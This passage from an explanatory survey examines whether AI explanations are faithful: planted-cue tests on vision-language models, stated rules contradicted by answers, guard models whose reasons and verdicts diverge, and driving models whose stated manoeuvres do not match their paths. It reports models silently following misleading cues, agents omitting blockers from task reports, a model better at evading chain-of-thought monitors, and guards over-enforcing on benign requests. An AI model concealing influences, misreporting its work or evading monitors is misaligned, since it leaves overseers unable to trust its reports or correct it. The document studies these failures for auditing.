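The model gave 49 wrong answers when both cues were present. Its explanations named only the text cue in 35 of these cases, only the image marks in three, both in five and neither in six. The explanations therefore mentioned at least one cue in 43 cases, but they mentioned the image marks in only eight.

This may be partly because a written suggestion is already in words, unlike a mark on a picture. The researchers never asked the model whether it could identify the marks, so it may have missed them, or detected them and left them out of its explanation. A perception question like those in SSU-Bench would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. In either case, an investigator who finds one influence mentioned in an explanation has no grounds for thinking it was the only one.

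Asking models to disclose cues did not reliably reduce errors or silent failures. In another condition, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the models to give their visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues. On 40 matched polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures fell from six to none, but it still got 39 of the 40 wrong. On 65 recoloured photographs, its error rate rose from 83% to 95%. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three. Silent failures rose in five of the 12.

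When the written suggestion came with a warning that it was from an earlier annotator and might be incorrect, silent failures on 49 polygon scenes fell from 39 to five, but errors stayed at 43. Showing the evidence also does not guarantee that the model uses it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied two models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason, and found that replacing the enlarged parts with the wrong regions hardly changed the answers.

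These samples are small. The matched groups contain 18 to 68 scenes, the open models have only 4 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers chose their main comparison after the fact. The rise in errors from 88% to 98% amounts to five scenes, and its 95% interval of 2 to 18 percentage points includes zero after correction for all 24 comparisons of this type. Silent failures fell by much more, 68 points, with an interval of 56 to 80. The increase in errors is therefore uncertain, but the argument requires only one case in which silent failures fell sharply and errors did not, and these 50 scenes are such a case.

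The same study includes some newer closed models, whose mention rates vary too much to summarise in one figure. With both misleading cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 BLINK questions and never mentioned them, but it followed them in none of 48 cases on the recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged them every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on two of 49 photographs but on 19 of 21 BLINK questions, and did not mention them in four of those 19. Some newer models therefore still follow misleading cues without mentioning them, and a model that rarely follows them on one kind of image may follow them often on another.

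### Referral notes and marked scans

In a hospital, such cues occur naturally. A referral letter names the suspected diagnosis, and a colleague may have circled something on the scan. Following these cues is often right. In the polygon study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 50 out of 100 to 91 with image marks and 96 with both cues when they pointed to the correct answer, but fell to 4 with image marks and 2 with both when they pointed to a wrong one.

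A triage model with this weakness would do well as long as the referring doctors were right. The hospital might believe it was getting an independent second opinion, and the model's stated reasons would support that belief, because they would describe a shadow on the lung and not mention the referral letter. The model would fail when the referring doctor was wrong, which is when a second opinion matters, and a reviewer reading the explanation afterwards would find no hint of where the error came from.

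Many medical researchers rely on such explanations anyway. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 217 treat it as a real account of the model's workings and base their method or a safety claim on it. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems such as driverless cars. The 40% figure for medicine is rough, because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts and only 35 were medical. It measures how much researchers trust these explanations. Neither this figure nor the tests with polygons can show how often a radiology model hides the influence of a referral letter.

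### Breaking a stated rule

Planted-cue tests catch omissions, whereas *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions between a model's stated rule and its answers. The researchers took black-and-white line drawings and coloured between 0% and 100% of each object's pixels. Some objects got their usual colour (a red ant), some an unusual one (a blue strawberry), and plain shapes got a random one. The researchers asked five VLMs and 173 people what share of an object must be red for them to call it red, and also what colour each object was. An answer is faithful if it gives the colour when the coloured share is at least the stated threshold, and "white" when it is below.

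There is no correct threshold, so nobody can fail through lack of skill or knowledge. GPT-5-mini still broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong usual colour. In one example, it set the threshold at 50%, described the apple as "predominantly white" and answered "red". Four of the five models named a colour for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects when the drawing contained no colour. The people and Claude Opus 4.6 never did this.

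The rules were unstable, and a rule that changes from case to case can justify almost any answer. When Qwen3.5-9B stated its rule with a picture in view, the threshold rose from 30% for uncoloured familiar objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones.

People did not follow their rules exactly either. Those who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings gave 60% on average but started using the colour name at about 33%. Those who stated it afterwards gave 52% and started at about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues still call the human participants faithful, because people are known to overestimate how much of an area is coloured, and because the stated and actual thresholds moved together. This reading is generous, since it rests on the averages of two groups. But overestimation doesn't explain why the models broke their rules, because they could estimate the coloured share accurately. The type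 of object made no difference to people's answers, whereas for the models an object's familiar colour often outweighed both the picture and the rule.

So if an operator asks the crossing assistant "When do you tell people not to cross?" and it answers "Whenever the signal is red", that answer is no evidence of how it will treat the next red signal. The operator would have to test the rule on photographs.

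### Can reasons be faithful without naming the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that planted-cue tests can count an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. Their paper responds to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. Any readable account of a model's calculation has to leave things out. Suppose the crossing assistant gives weight to the empty road, the width of the street and the brother's opinion, but reports only the first two. Its account is incomplete, but what it does report may be accurate. A test that checks only for a mention of the brother's opinion would mark the whole account as unfaithful.

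The researchers first gave three small language models multiple-choice questions containing one of three cues: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer placed in metadata, or black squares marking an option. When the cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it, which reproduced a familiar result. The researchers then ran other tests on the chains that omitted the cue.

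One test replaced the model's reasoning chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that didn't mention what swayed the model passed this test, and the highest rate was 60%. Another test trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

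They also asked whether the model would mention the cue if it had more chances. Out of n samples in which the answer moved to the suggested one, c mention the cue. The chance that at least one of k samples drawn from these mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, and the other two models stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise as a sign that the model was using the professor's opinion all along and only sometimes had room to report it.

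This inference is weaker than it looks because different base rates could produce both curves without any hidden wish to disclose. If a model mentions the cue in a random 10 of 100 samples, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is already about 0.84. A cue that it mentions once in a thousand samples would give an almost flat line. The language model that detected mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The researchers repeated the two tests on altered reasoning with chains that contained no words from the cue, and those results held, but they did not recheck the sampling result this way.

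Their best evidence is a mediation analysis, which divides the cue's influence between two routes. Let P(question, reasons) be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer. Then:

direct effect = P(question with cue, old reasons) − P(question without cue, old reasons)

indirect effect = P(question without cue, new reasons) − P(question without cue, old reasons)

The old reasons are those the model wrote without the cue, and the new reasons are those it wrote with the cue but without mentioning it. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the professor's cue and kept only the new reasons. In all three small models and on all three question sets, these reasons alone still pushed the model towards the professor's answer. The cue had therefore shaped the reasoning, which in turn helped produce the answer.

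This refutes the claim that chains of thought which don't mention an influence are always rationalisations after the fact. It is less reassuring for someone reading the explanation, because even if the brother's opinion biased the reasoning towards "yes" and that reasoning caused the answer, the reader cannot tell from it that the brother's opinion played a part.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain of thought need not report every internal computation, and they cite the warning that planted-cue tests can overstate the problem. But they require it to identify all the causally important factors. A cue that reverses the answer is surely one of these, so they count its omission as a failure of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava count it as incompleteness. Both sides agree that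 models often leave out something that changed the answer, and recommend checking a chain of thought with other methods before relying on it.

After the reply, it is no longer reasonable to treat a mention rate of 25% as proof that the other 75% of explanations are false. They may describe real steps, and they remain useful as clues. But an explanation's omission of a cue is still no evidence that the cue had no effect. That is what matters to an injured person, because the missing factor may be the one that changed a "no" to a "yes". The polygon result also stands, because it only compares mentions with answers and does not depend on how "faithful" is defined. The evidence on broken rules stands too, because compression does not explain why a model would write "predominantly white" under a 50% rule and then answer "red".

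### Obstacles missing from the report

The need to be brief is a poor reason for a model to omit a short, relevant fact that it knows. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which carry out long tasks and then report on their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

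The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. He expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, although he grants that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

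The same omission would be dangerous in safety inspections, which these tests did not cover. Suppose a site-inspection model receives 40 photographs of a scaffold, fails to open 12 of them and outputs, "No missing guard rails found." The sentence is true of the 28 photographs it opened. The site manager will assume it covers the whole scaffold, and will learn otherwise only by comparing the report with a log of the files the model opened.

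## Does the decision follow from the stated reasons?

Suppose the crossing assistant writes, "The light is red and a van is coming from the left," and then answers "Yes." It has named everything that matters, but the answer does not follow from what it wrote.

A verdict can follow from the stated reasons in two senses. It *agrees* with them if someone who accepted the reasons would reach the same verdict. It *depends* on them if different reasons would have led the model to a different verdict. Either can hold without the other. For example, suppose the assistant's answer is in effect fixed as "yes" by the time it has processed the photograph, and it then writes a sentence supporting that answer. The sentence and the answer will agree, but changing the sentence would not change the answer.

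Anyone can check by reading whether a decision agrees with the stated reasons, but checking whether it depends on them takes an experiment. Researchers can let a model write its reasons, stop it before the verdict, edit, remove or resample the reasons, and then let it continue. These tests change the reasons and look at the decision, unlike planted-cue tests, which change the input and look at the reasons. Researchers have run them on guard models, where the decision is a label, and on driving models, where it is a path.

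### Guard models with and without reasons

A label-only guard reads a message and outputs a label such as "harmful". A reasoning guard writes a chain of thought first and then the label. Developers of reasoning guards expect the extra text to make verdicts more accurate and easier to explain, but it also makes the guard much slower.

In June 2026 Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether the text improves accuracy. The experiment used the public training data of GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard: 127,465 examples, each with the correct labels and a written chain of reasoning. Na trained the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in two ways. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. The data, the training schedule and the starting model were the same. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share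 of flagged messages that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Llama version with reasoning scored 81.35 and the version without it 81.42, averaged over three kinds of moderation task and three training runs. On a second base model, T5, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na treats this as supporting evidence only, because T5 may handle long outputs poorly. Na also released LeanGuard, a label-only guard with 395 million weights that scores 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation a reasoning guard needs. LeanGuard's base model is newer, so the Llama comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning.

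Two guards can have the same F1 and still disagree about many messages, so equal scores do not show that a reasoning guard ignores its reasons. Na ran two more experiments on the reasoning guard. In the first, the guard generated its reasons afresh several times for each message, and the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of messages. In the second, Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the verdict from the model's internal vector at the moment of decision, then applied it to vectors from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard largely justifies a verdict it has already reached.

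That may be right, but neither experiment establishes it. When a guard resamples its reasons for the same message, it usually produces the same argument in different words. If all twenty chains contain the argument that the message is a threat, the verdict will stay the same whether or not it depends on them. A better test would insert a chain containing the opposite argument. The probe has a similar weakness, because even when a verdict can be predicted early, later text could still have changed it.

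Na's tests also cover only fairly small guards and short, single-step labelling tasks. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several interacting conditions or the guard has to look something up, and suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to show this benefit.

If the 5% rate held on a platform that screens a million messages a day, about 51,000 verdicts a day would depend on which chain of thought the program happened to sample. Someone who sent one of these messages could post the same words again and get a different result. A moderator handling an appeal can find these cases by running the message through the guard several times, without knowing how the guard works internally.

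### From policy to reasons to verdict

A guard is supposed to apply a written policy. It can fail by misapplying the policy in its reasons, or by giving a verdict that contradicts those reasons. In *ConsisGuard* (May 2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues call a guard reliable only if its reasons apply the policy correctly and its verdict follows from them. They name this property policy execution consistency.

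A language model acting as judge scores each link from 1 to 10. *Policy grounding* measures whether the reasons apply the right rule to the message correctly. *Decision entailment* measures whether the verdict follows from the reasons, and a verdict that is the opposite of what the reasons conclude gets 3 at most. The overall score is a weighted average:

S = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

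Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the second link can break. In *under-enforcement* the reasons identify a danger but the verdict is "safe". Suppose someone receives the message "I know which bus your daughter takes." The guard writes that this is a veiled threat against a child, which the policy forbids, and labels it "unharmful". In *over-enforcement* the reasons describe something permitted but the verdict is "harmful". A user might ask how to kill a frozen program, and the guard might write that this is an ordinary computing question and block it anyway. (Both examples are invented.)

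For an audit, separate scores for grounding and entailment are more useful than their average, which can hide such failures. If the two are weighted equally, the guard that recognised the threat might score 9 for grounding and 2 for entailment, averaging 5.5, the same as a guard that is mediocre at both.

To reduce these failures, Wang and colleagues first had a stronger "teacher" model write reasons for training examples, given the policy, the message and the correct verdict. They discarded examples with low consistency scores and trained the guard on the rest. They then identified the attention heads most involved in writing reasons and in giving the verdict, and summarised each group's activity as a vector. Further training kept these two vectors, and the difference between them, close to their values in consistent examples. This was meant to preserve the internal link between reasons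 and verdict as well as the wording.

For the version with 7 billion weights, the average consistency score on prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.11 after the first step and to 9.39 after the second. F1 rose from 69.94 to 81.10 and then to 81.58. Wang and colleagues report that under-enforcement and over-enforcement both became rarer.

Most of the gain therefore came from training on well-matched examples. The evidence that the second step strengthens the link is weak. That step added 0.28 to the consistency score, but the same untrained model's score varies by more than that between two of the paper's comparisons (8.02 and 8.39). Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached a higher consistency score (9.65) but a lower F1 (80.69).

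A more basic limit is that decision entailment only measures whether the stated reasons agree with the verdict. A label-only guard could score 10 every time if a separate program wrote a suitable paragraph for each verdict. The teacher's examples are somewhat similar, since the teacher had the answer before it wrote the reasons. A low score still shows that something went wrong, as when a guard calls a message a threat and then passes it, but a high score doesn't show whether the reasons affected the verdict.

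### Testing the phrases that a guard cites

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object to training guards on reasons written to support an already known answer. Their guard, ARBITER, must write the best case that a message is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, then a short deliberation and a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the exact words that make the message unsafe.

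These lists can be tested by experiment. For messages that ARBITER had correctly labelled unsafe, the researchers deleted the cited phrases, ran the guard again and measured the average drop in the probability of "unsafe":

comprehensiveness = average of (probability before deletion − probability after deletion)

The average probability was 0.99 before any phrases were deleted. Deleting all the cited phrases lowered it to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. Deleting only the first phrase lowered it to between 0.47 and 0.88.

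The verdicts clearly depend on the cited words, a link that most stated reasons lack, and a reviewer can repeat the test on a single disputed message. But deleting the words also changes the message. Removing "poison" from a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog removes most of the danger, so any competent guard should become less confident, whether or not it had cited that word. The researchers did not compare the drop in confidence with the drop from deleting other phrases of the same length. Where the probability stayed at 0.56, the list of cited words had probably also left out some of the evidence.

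The method does not help explain missed dangers. When ARBITER labels a message safe, its explanation is only the words "safe prompt". If it mislabelled the threat about the bus, the recipient would have no phrase to examine, and the only account of the mistake would be the two short arguments and the deliberation.

Those deliberations are less dependable than the phrases. Two annotators read 200 of them, and each found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of cases. The next line, which names the winner, agreed with the label in 99.5%, so most of the mismatches arose between the deliberation and that line. Some deliberations may not have favored either side, since training limited them to about 40 tokens.

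### Reasons written after the verdict

Writing out both arguments takes time. In a follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) replaced the written reasoning with 32 special tokens that have no readable meaning. The new guard, LR-Guard, processes these tokens together with the message and returns a verdict in about half a second, roughly 19 times as fast as ARBITER on the same hardware. If someone asks for the reasons, a separate component generates them from the guard's stored internal state.

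The special tokens affect the verdict. When the researchers replaced the tokens' internal activity with activity from another message that had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the right answer. But editing the readable text could not change the verdict, because the guard produces that text after the verdict and never feeds it back.

The researchers also trained the component to reproduce what ARBITER would have written about the same message, so the text is in a sense ARBITER's. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about a similar arrangement, in which a text generator attached to a model learns to produce suitable explanations. One annotator checked 100 reconstructions. All three parts preserved the meaning of ARBITER's text in 72 cases, and the deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's own verdict in 85.

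Suppose a platform removes a post in March and the user complains in June. The platform then has LR-Guard generate reasons and puts them in the file. If the file shows only "Reasons" above "Verdict: unsafe", a reader will assume that the reasons were generated in March and led to the verdict. The platform should record in the file when the reasons were generated and that they had no part in the verdict. A reviewer can still use the labelled text to decide which reading of the post to examine. Na similarly proposes generating a separate explanation for LeanGuard's verdicts only when an auditor asks for one, and that explanation would need the same label.

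With a reconstruction, we at least know that the reasons came after the verdict. A conventional reasoning guard writes its reasons before the verdict, but only an experiment can show whether they influenced it.

### Editing a driving model's reasons

Driving models make the more demanding experiment possible because a path, unlike a label, can change by a little or a lot. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models that write reasons before they produce a path: AutoVLA, ORION, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers kept the camera images the same, changed the reasons and let each model plan again.

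They made five kinds of change: they deleted the reasons, replaced them with meaningless filler of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a fixed template. A rewrite might turn "nudge left" into "nudge right", and a negation might turn "stop for the pedestrian" into a statement that the way is clear.

A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also paraphrased the original reasons and subtracted the effect:

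effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

They measured the change as the average distance between matching points on the two paths. They also blanked the cameras, to have a change to compare the others against. The table gives the results in metres for ORION on 799 scenes from one dataset and for the other models on 349 driving events from another.

| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
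|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when their reasons were deleted than when the meaning was changed. They seem to need some normal text in that position, but its content matters much less. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted more to changes in meaning. All three changes moved its path by about half a metre or more, while deleting its reasons had almost the same effect as paraphrasing them.

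Removal tests alone can miss the effect of a model's stated reasons. Alpamayo-1.5 can plan without its reasons, so an engineer who only deleted them would have concluded that they did not matter. However, wrong reasons can still lead it to plan badly.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and action weak, because even the strongest edit to the stated reasons moved Alpamayo-1.5's path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The same edit moved the end of the planned path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is a large difference when the car is beside a cyclist. The reasons affect the path much less than the images do, but enough that a developer couldn't ignore a false one.

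The test is unnecessary for some models. The researchers left out OmniDrive because its planner does not receive the written reasons, so those reasons cannot affect the plan. A developer can establish this from the design.

### Does the car go where the text says?

The researchers also compared the unedited reasons with the unedited paths. For each scene in which a model said it would go left or right, they checked which side its path ended on.

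AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and in 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is about what chance would produce. The typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA on the first dataset.

The test may be too strict for the Alpamayo models. Many of their sentences describe a "nudge" around an obstacle, and a car that nudges right and then returns to its lane may end up to the left or right of the line it started on. Even so, someone who read "left" in the log could not have used it to tell where the planned path ended.

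Strangely, each model does well on only one of the two tests. AutoVLA's words match its path, but changing their meaning hardly moves the path. Changes in meaning do move Alpamayo-1.5's path, though the model's own words do not predict the direction.

AutoVLA's result is easier to explain. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images, and if the instruction influences both the text and the path, the two will match even if neither causes the other. In Alpamayo-1.5, the text may affect speed more than steering, but this is a guess, because the edits changed decisions about speed, direction or both, and the published averages do not separate these cases.

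AutoVLA's text would give a passenger the better forecast of what the car is about to do, but it would be a worse guide for an engineer who wanted to correct the car's behaviour by correcting its reasons.

### Removing the object named in the reasons

In another experiment, the researchers took objects that a model had given as reasons for its action, such as a stopped truck, and used an image editor to remove them, along with their shadows and reflections, from every camera view. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Each model then generated new reasons and a new path.

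The new reasons never described the missing object as still present, which is encouraging because it shows that the text is connected to the images. But the path did not always match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 originally generated text about nudging right because of a truck. With the truck gone, the text changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues describe such cases but do not report how often they occur.

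The experiment also covers only objects that the models mentioned. It reveals nothing about a child whom the text leaves out.

### A conflicting result from one scene

A month earlier, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) had reported that changing the reasons had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5. In a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, the researchers replaced the model's own reasons with five others, which called for caution, an emergency stop, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. The five resulting paths stayed close together, although they would have spread apart if the model had acted on the inserted reasons. This held even when the researchers also hid the images and the car's recent movement. The inserted reasons did not affect OpenREAD, another driving model, as long as it had the images, but its paths began to spread once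 the images were hidden.

The disagreement with Manalu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Chembu and colleagues used one scene and judged the spread from plotted paths. Manalu and colleagues measured distances over hundreds of events, with three runs of each and a paraphrase for comparison. An average effect of 0.64 metres could come from no effect in many scenes and a large one in others, so the green-light scene may be one of those with no effect. The inserted reasons also differed. Chembu and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch, and some, such as a claim that the light had turned red, flatly contradicted the images. Many of the edits by Manalu and colleagues stayed closer to what the model had written.

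The main text of *CausalDriveBench* uses one scene to show that Alpamayo-1.5 can ignore its stated reasons, and one scene is enough for that. The appendix goes further and claims that the model's planner never reads those reasons, which one scene cannot establish and the later measurements contradict. In both studies, Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path when its reasons were removed.

The main part of *CausalDriveBench* supports the wider concern with much more data. It tests 13 models on 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a green light may be why the car drives on, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked van may not matter at all. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with how closely the models' paths matched those of human drivers. A model that explains a junction well therefore may not drive through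 it well, and vice versa.

### Training driving models for faithfulness

If a model's actions don't match its stated reasoning, developers can try to train it so that they do. Alpamayo-1.5 has already had training of this kind, which, according to Chembu and colleagues, rewarded good reasoning, good paths and a match between the two. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested has the same architecture but did not have that stage of training, so comparing the two models gives a rough idea of its effect. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to every change of meaning, but it was no better at going in the direction it stated (46% of scenes, against 49% for Alpamayo-R1).

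In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (July 2026) argued that matching the action to the words is too weak a goal. They compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after this kind of training, and a person judged whether the reasons fitted the image. The path often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

Their alternative divides the reasons into a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre. A separate model called Pinocchio checks five links:

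- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

The last check catches cases where the path fits a vague manoeuvre such as "yield" but not the reason given for it. Ideally, each of the five links scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and the total is the product of these scores, so one failed link makes the whole account inconsistent. In practice, Pinocchio estimates the probability that each link holds, and the driving model receives a reward for higher estimates.

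Foutter and colleagues report that faithfulness improved by 4% over the best existing method for aligning words and actions, and by 18% over training for accurate paths alone. Driving performance stayed competitive. On artificial images of rare situations, such as a fallen tree across the lane, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to the change as a leading driving model did.

"Faithfulness" here means consistency as Pinocchio measures it. Foutter and colleagues note that a faithful model must be consistent, but a consistent model may still calculate its path without using the text. AutoVLA comes close to being such a model. Rewarding a model for satisfying a critic also risks teaching it to write text that the critic likes. The result on rare situations is the best answer to that concern, since it measures what the model does when the scene changes. The edits and paraphrases used by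 Manalu and colleagues would be a stronger test of the trained model.

Training a model's words and actions to match may also worsen its reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on the questions in *CausalDriveBench* than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model with the same language backbone. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for matching is responsible, because it discourages correct reasoning that does not fit an ordinary path. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points lower than its own general counterpart. Their explanation is a hypothesis drawn from three models, and nobody has retrained one with a different reward to test it.

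### What a stated reason can be used for

In content moderation, a mismatch between a guard's reasons and its verdict is a useful warning sign. A platform can hold back any message that its guard describes as a threat but labels safe, and have a person read it. This takes little effort and requires no assumption about how the guard works. Cited phrases are also useful, because the user can see which words were at issue and a moderator can delete them and run the message again. The platform should not treat the reasons as proof that the guard applied the policy. If it owes the user a justification, a person should compare the message with the policy and sign the result.

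The text a driving model writes is best treated as a clue to what the model has detected. "Pedestrian at the crossing" in a log suggests that the model detected a pedestrian. It does not establish that the car slowed for the pedestrian, and a crash investigator who recorded the pedestrian as the cause of the slowing would be guessing. With the model's weights and the stored images, the investigator could remove the pedestrian from the images, or edit the sentence, and measure how the planned path changes.

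A developer could also have the car compare each stated manoeuvre with the planned path before acting. For AutoVLA, this check would have raised an alarm in 15 of 202 scenes, few enough to examine. For Alpamayo-1.5, it would have raised one in 84 of 155 scenes, which makes it useless as an alarm and is a good reason not to show the text to passengers. The text can't replace a check of the path itself for either model, because a car can carry out the stated manoeuvre exactly and still hit someone.

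None of these studies tested triage, site inspection or robot arms, and the four driving models differed too much to assume that a result for one system holds for another. A hospital can run the basic experiment on its own triage model if the software lets it edit the model's reasons. It would take a set of old cases, change "no sign of bleeding" to "active bleeding" in the reasons, and see whether "routine" becomes "urgent". For comparison, it would also paraphrase the original sentence without changing its meaning. If changing the reason does not change the label, nurses should know that the label does not depend on the reasons shown beside it.

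## Can heat maps, feature scores and counterfactuals explain a single verdict?

Some explanation tools use the model's inputs, outputs or internal numbers instead of its stated reasons. An engineer runs them after the verdict. For the "Yes" at the kerb, a heat map would colour the parts of the photograph that mattered most. Feature scores would give the light and each car a number. A counterfactual would name a change that turns the answer into "No", such as a van ten metres closer. These outputs can mislead too, although they look more objective than the model's written reasons because a program calculates them by a fixed method.

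### Heat maps

The heat map that takes the least computation shows the model's attention to each part of the image, but it doesn't measure how each part affects the verdict. Another kind uses occlusion to measure that effect. A program covers one patch of the image, runs the model again, records how much the answer's score changes, and repeats this for every patch.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared attention with occlusion on chest X-rays, covering 256 patches per image. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical VLM, the patches with the most attention were slightly less likely to be the ones that mattered (correlations of −0.05 to −0.17). On a second dataset the correlations were about +0.06, so attention was almost no guide to which patches mattered. None of five other ways of drawing the map came close to identifying them either. Another model, LLaVA-Rad,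 had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect to map. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays did mark the radiologists' regions better than chance, so heat maps can work on such images, although the comparison with occlusion covered only VLMs.

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a better map, which needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. Then:

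heat of a cell = P("yes" for its row) × P("yes" for its column)

This takes 16 queries, against 65 for occlusion on the same grid and thousands for RISE, an older method that covers random parts of the image. When the researchers greyed out the hottest eighth of each image, 53% of the model's correct answers about text in pictures changed, compared with 49% for an occlusion map, 19% for an attention map and 8% for random cells. On more general questions the figures were 22%, 18%, 3% and 4.5%, in the same order.

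The formula can highlight the wrong areas when a crossing has two hazards. If the red light is at the top left and a car is at the bottom right, their rows and columns all score high, so the top right and bottom left are highlighted too. Even a correct map shows only a location, so a bright patch over the traffic light could appear whether the model identified the light as red or mistook it for green.

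### Shapley scores for a light and a car

SHAP, the best-known method for scoring features, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The score of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their real values and the rest are set to their baseline values. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the output for the baseline.

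Suppose three models rate the danger of crossing from 0 to 100 and answer "No" from 50 upwards. The photograph shows a red light and an approaching car, and the baseline is a green light and an empty road. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Light | Car | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | None | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Green | Approaching | 90 | 0 | 45 |
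| Red | Approaching | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With two features, the formula for the light becomes:

φ(light) = ½ [v(light) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(car)]

- Model A: ½ (90 − 0) + ½ (90 − 90) = 45
- Model B: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (90 − 0) = 45
- Model C: ½ (45 − 0) + ½ (90 − 45) = 45

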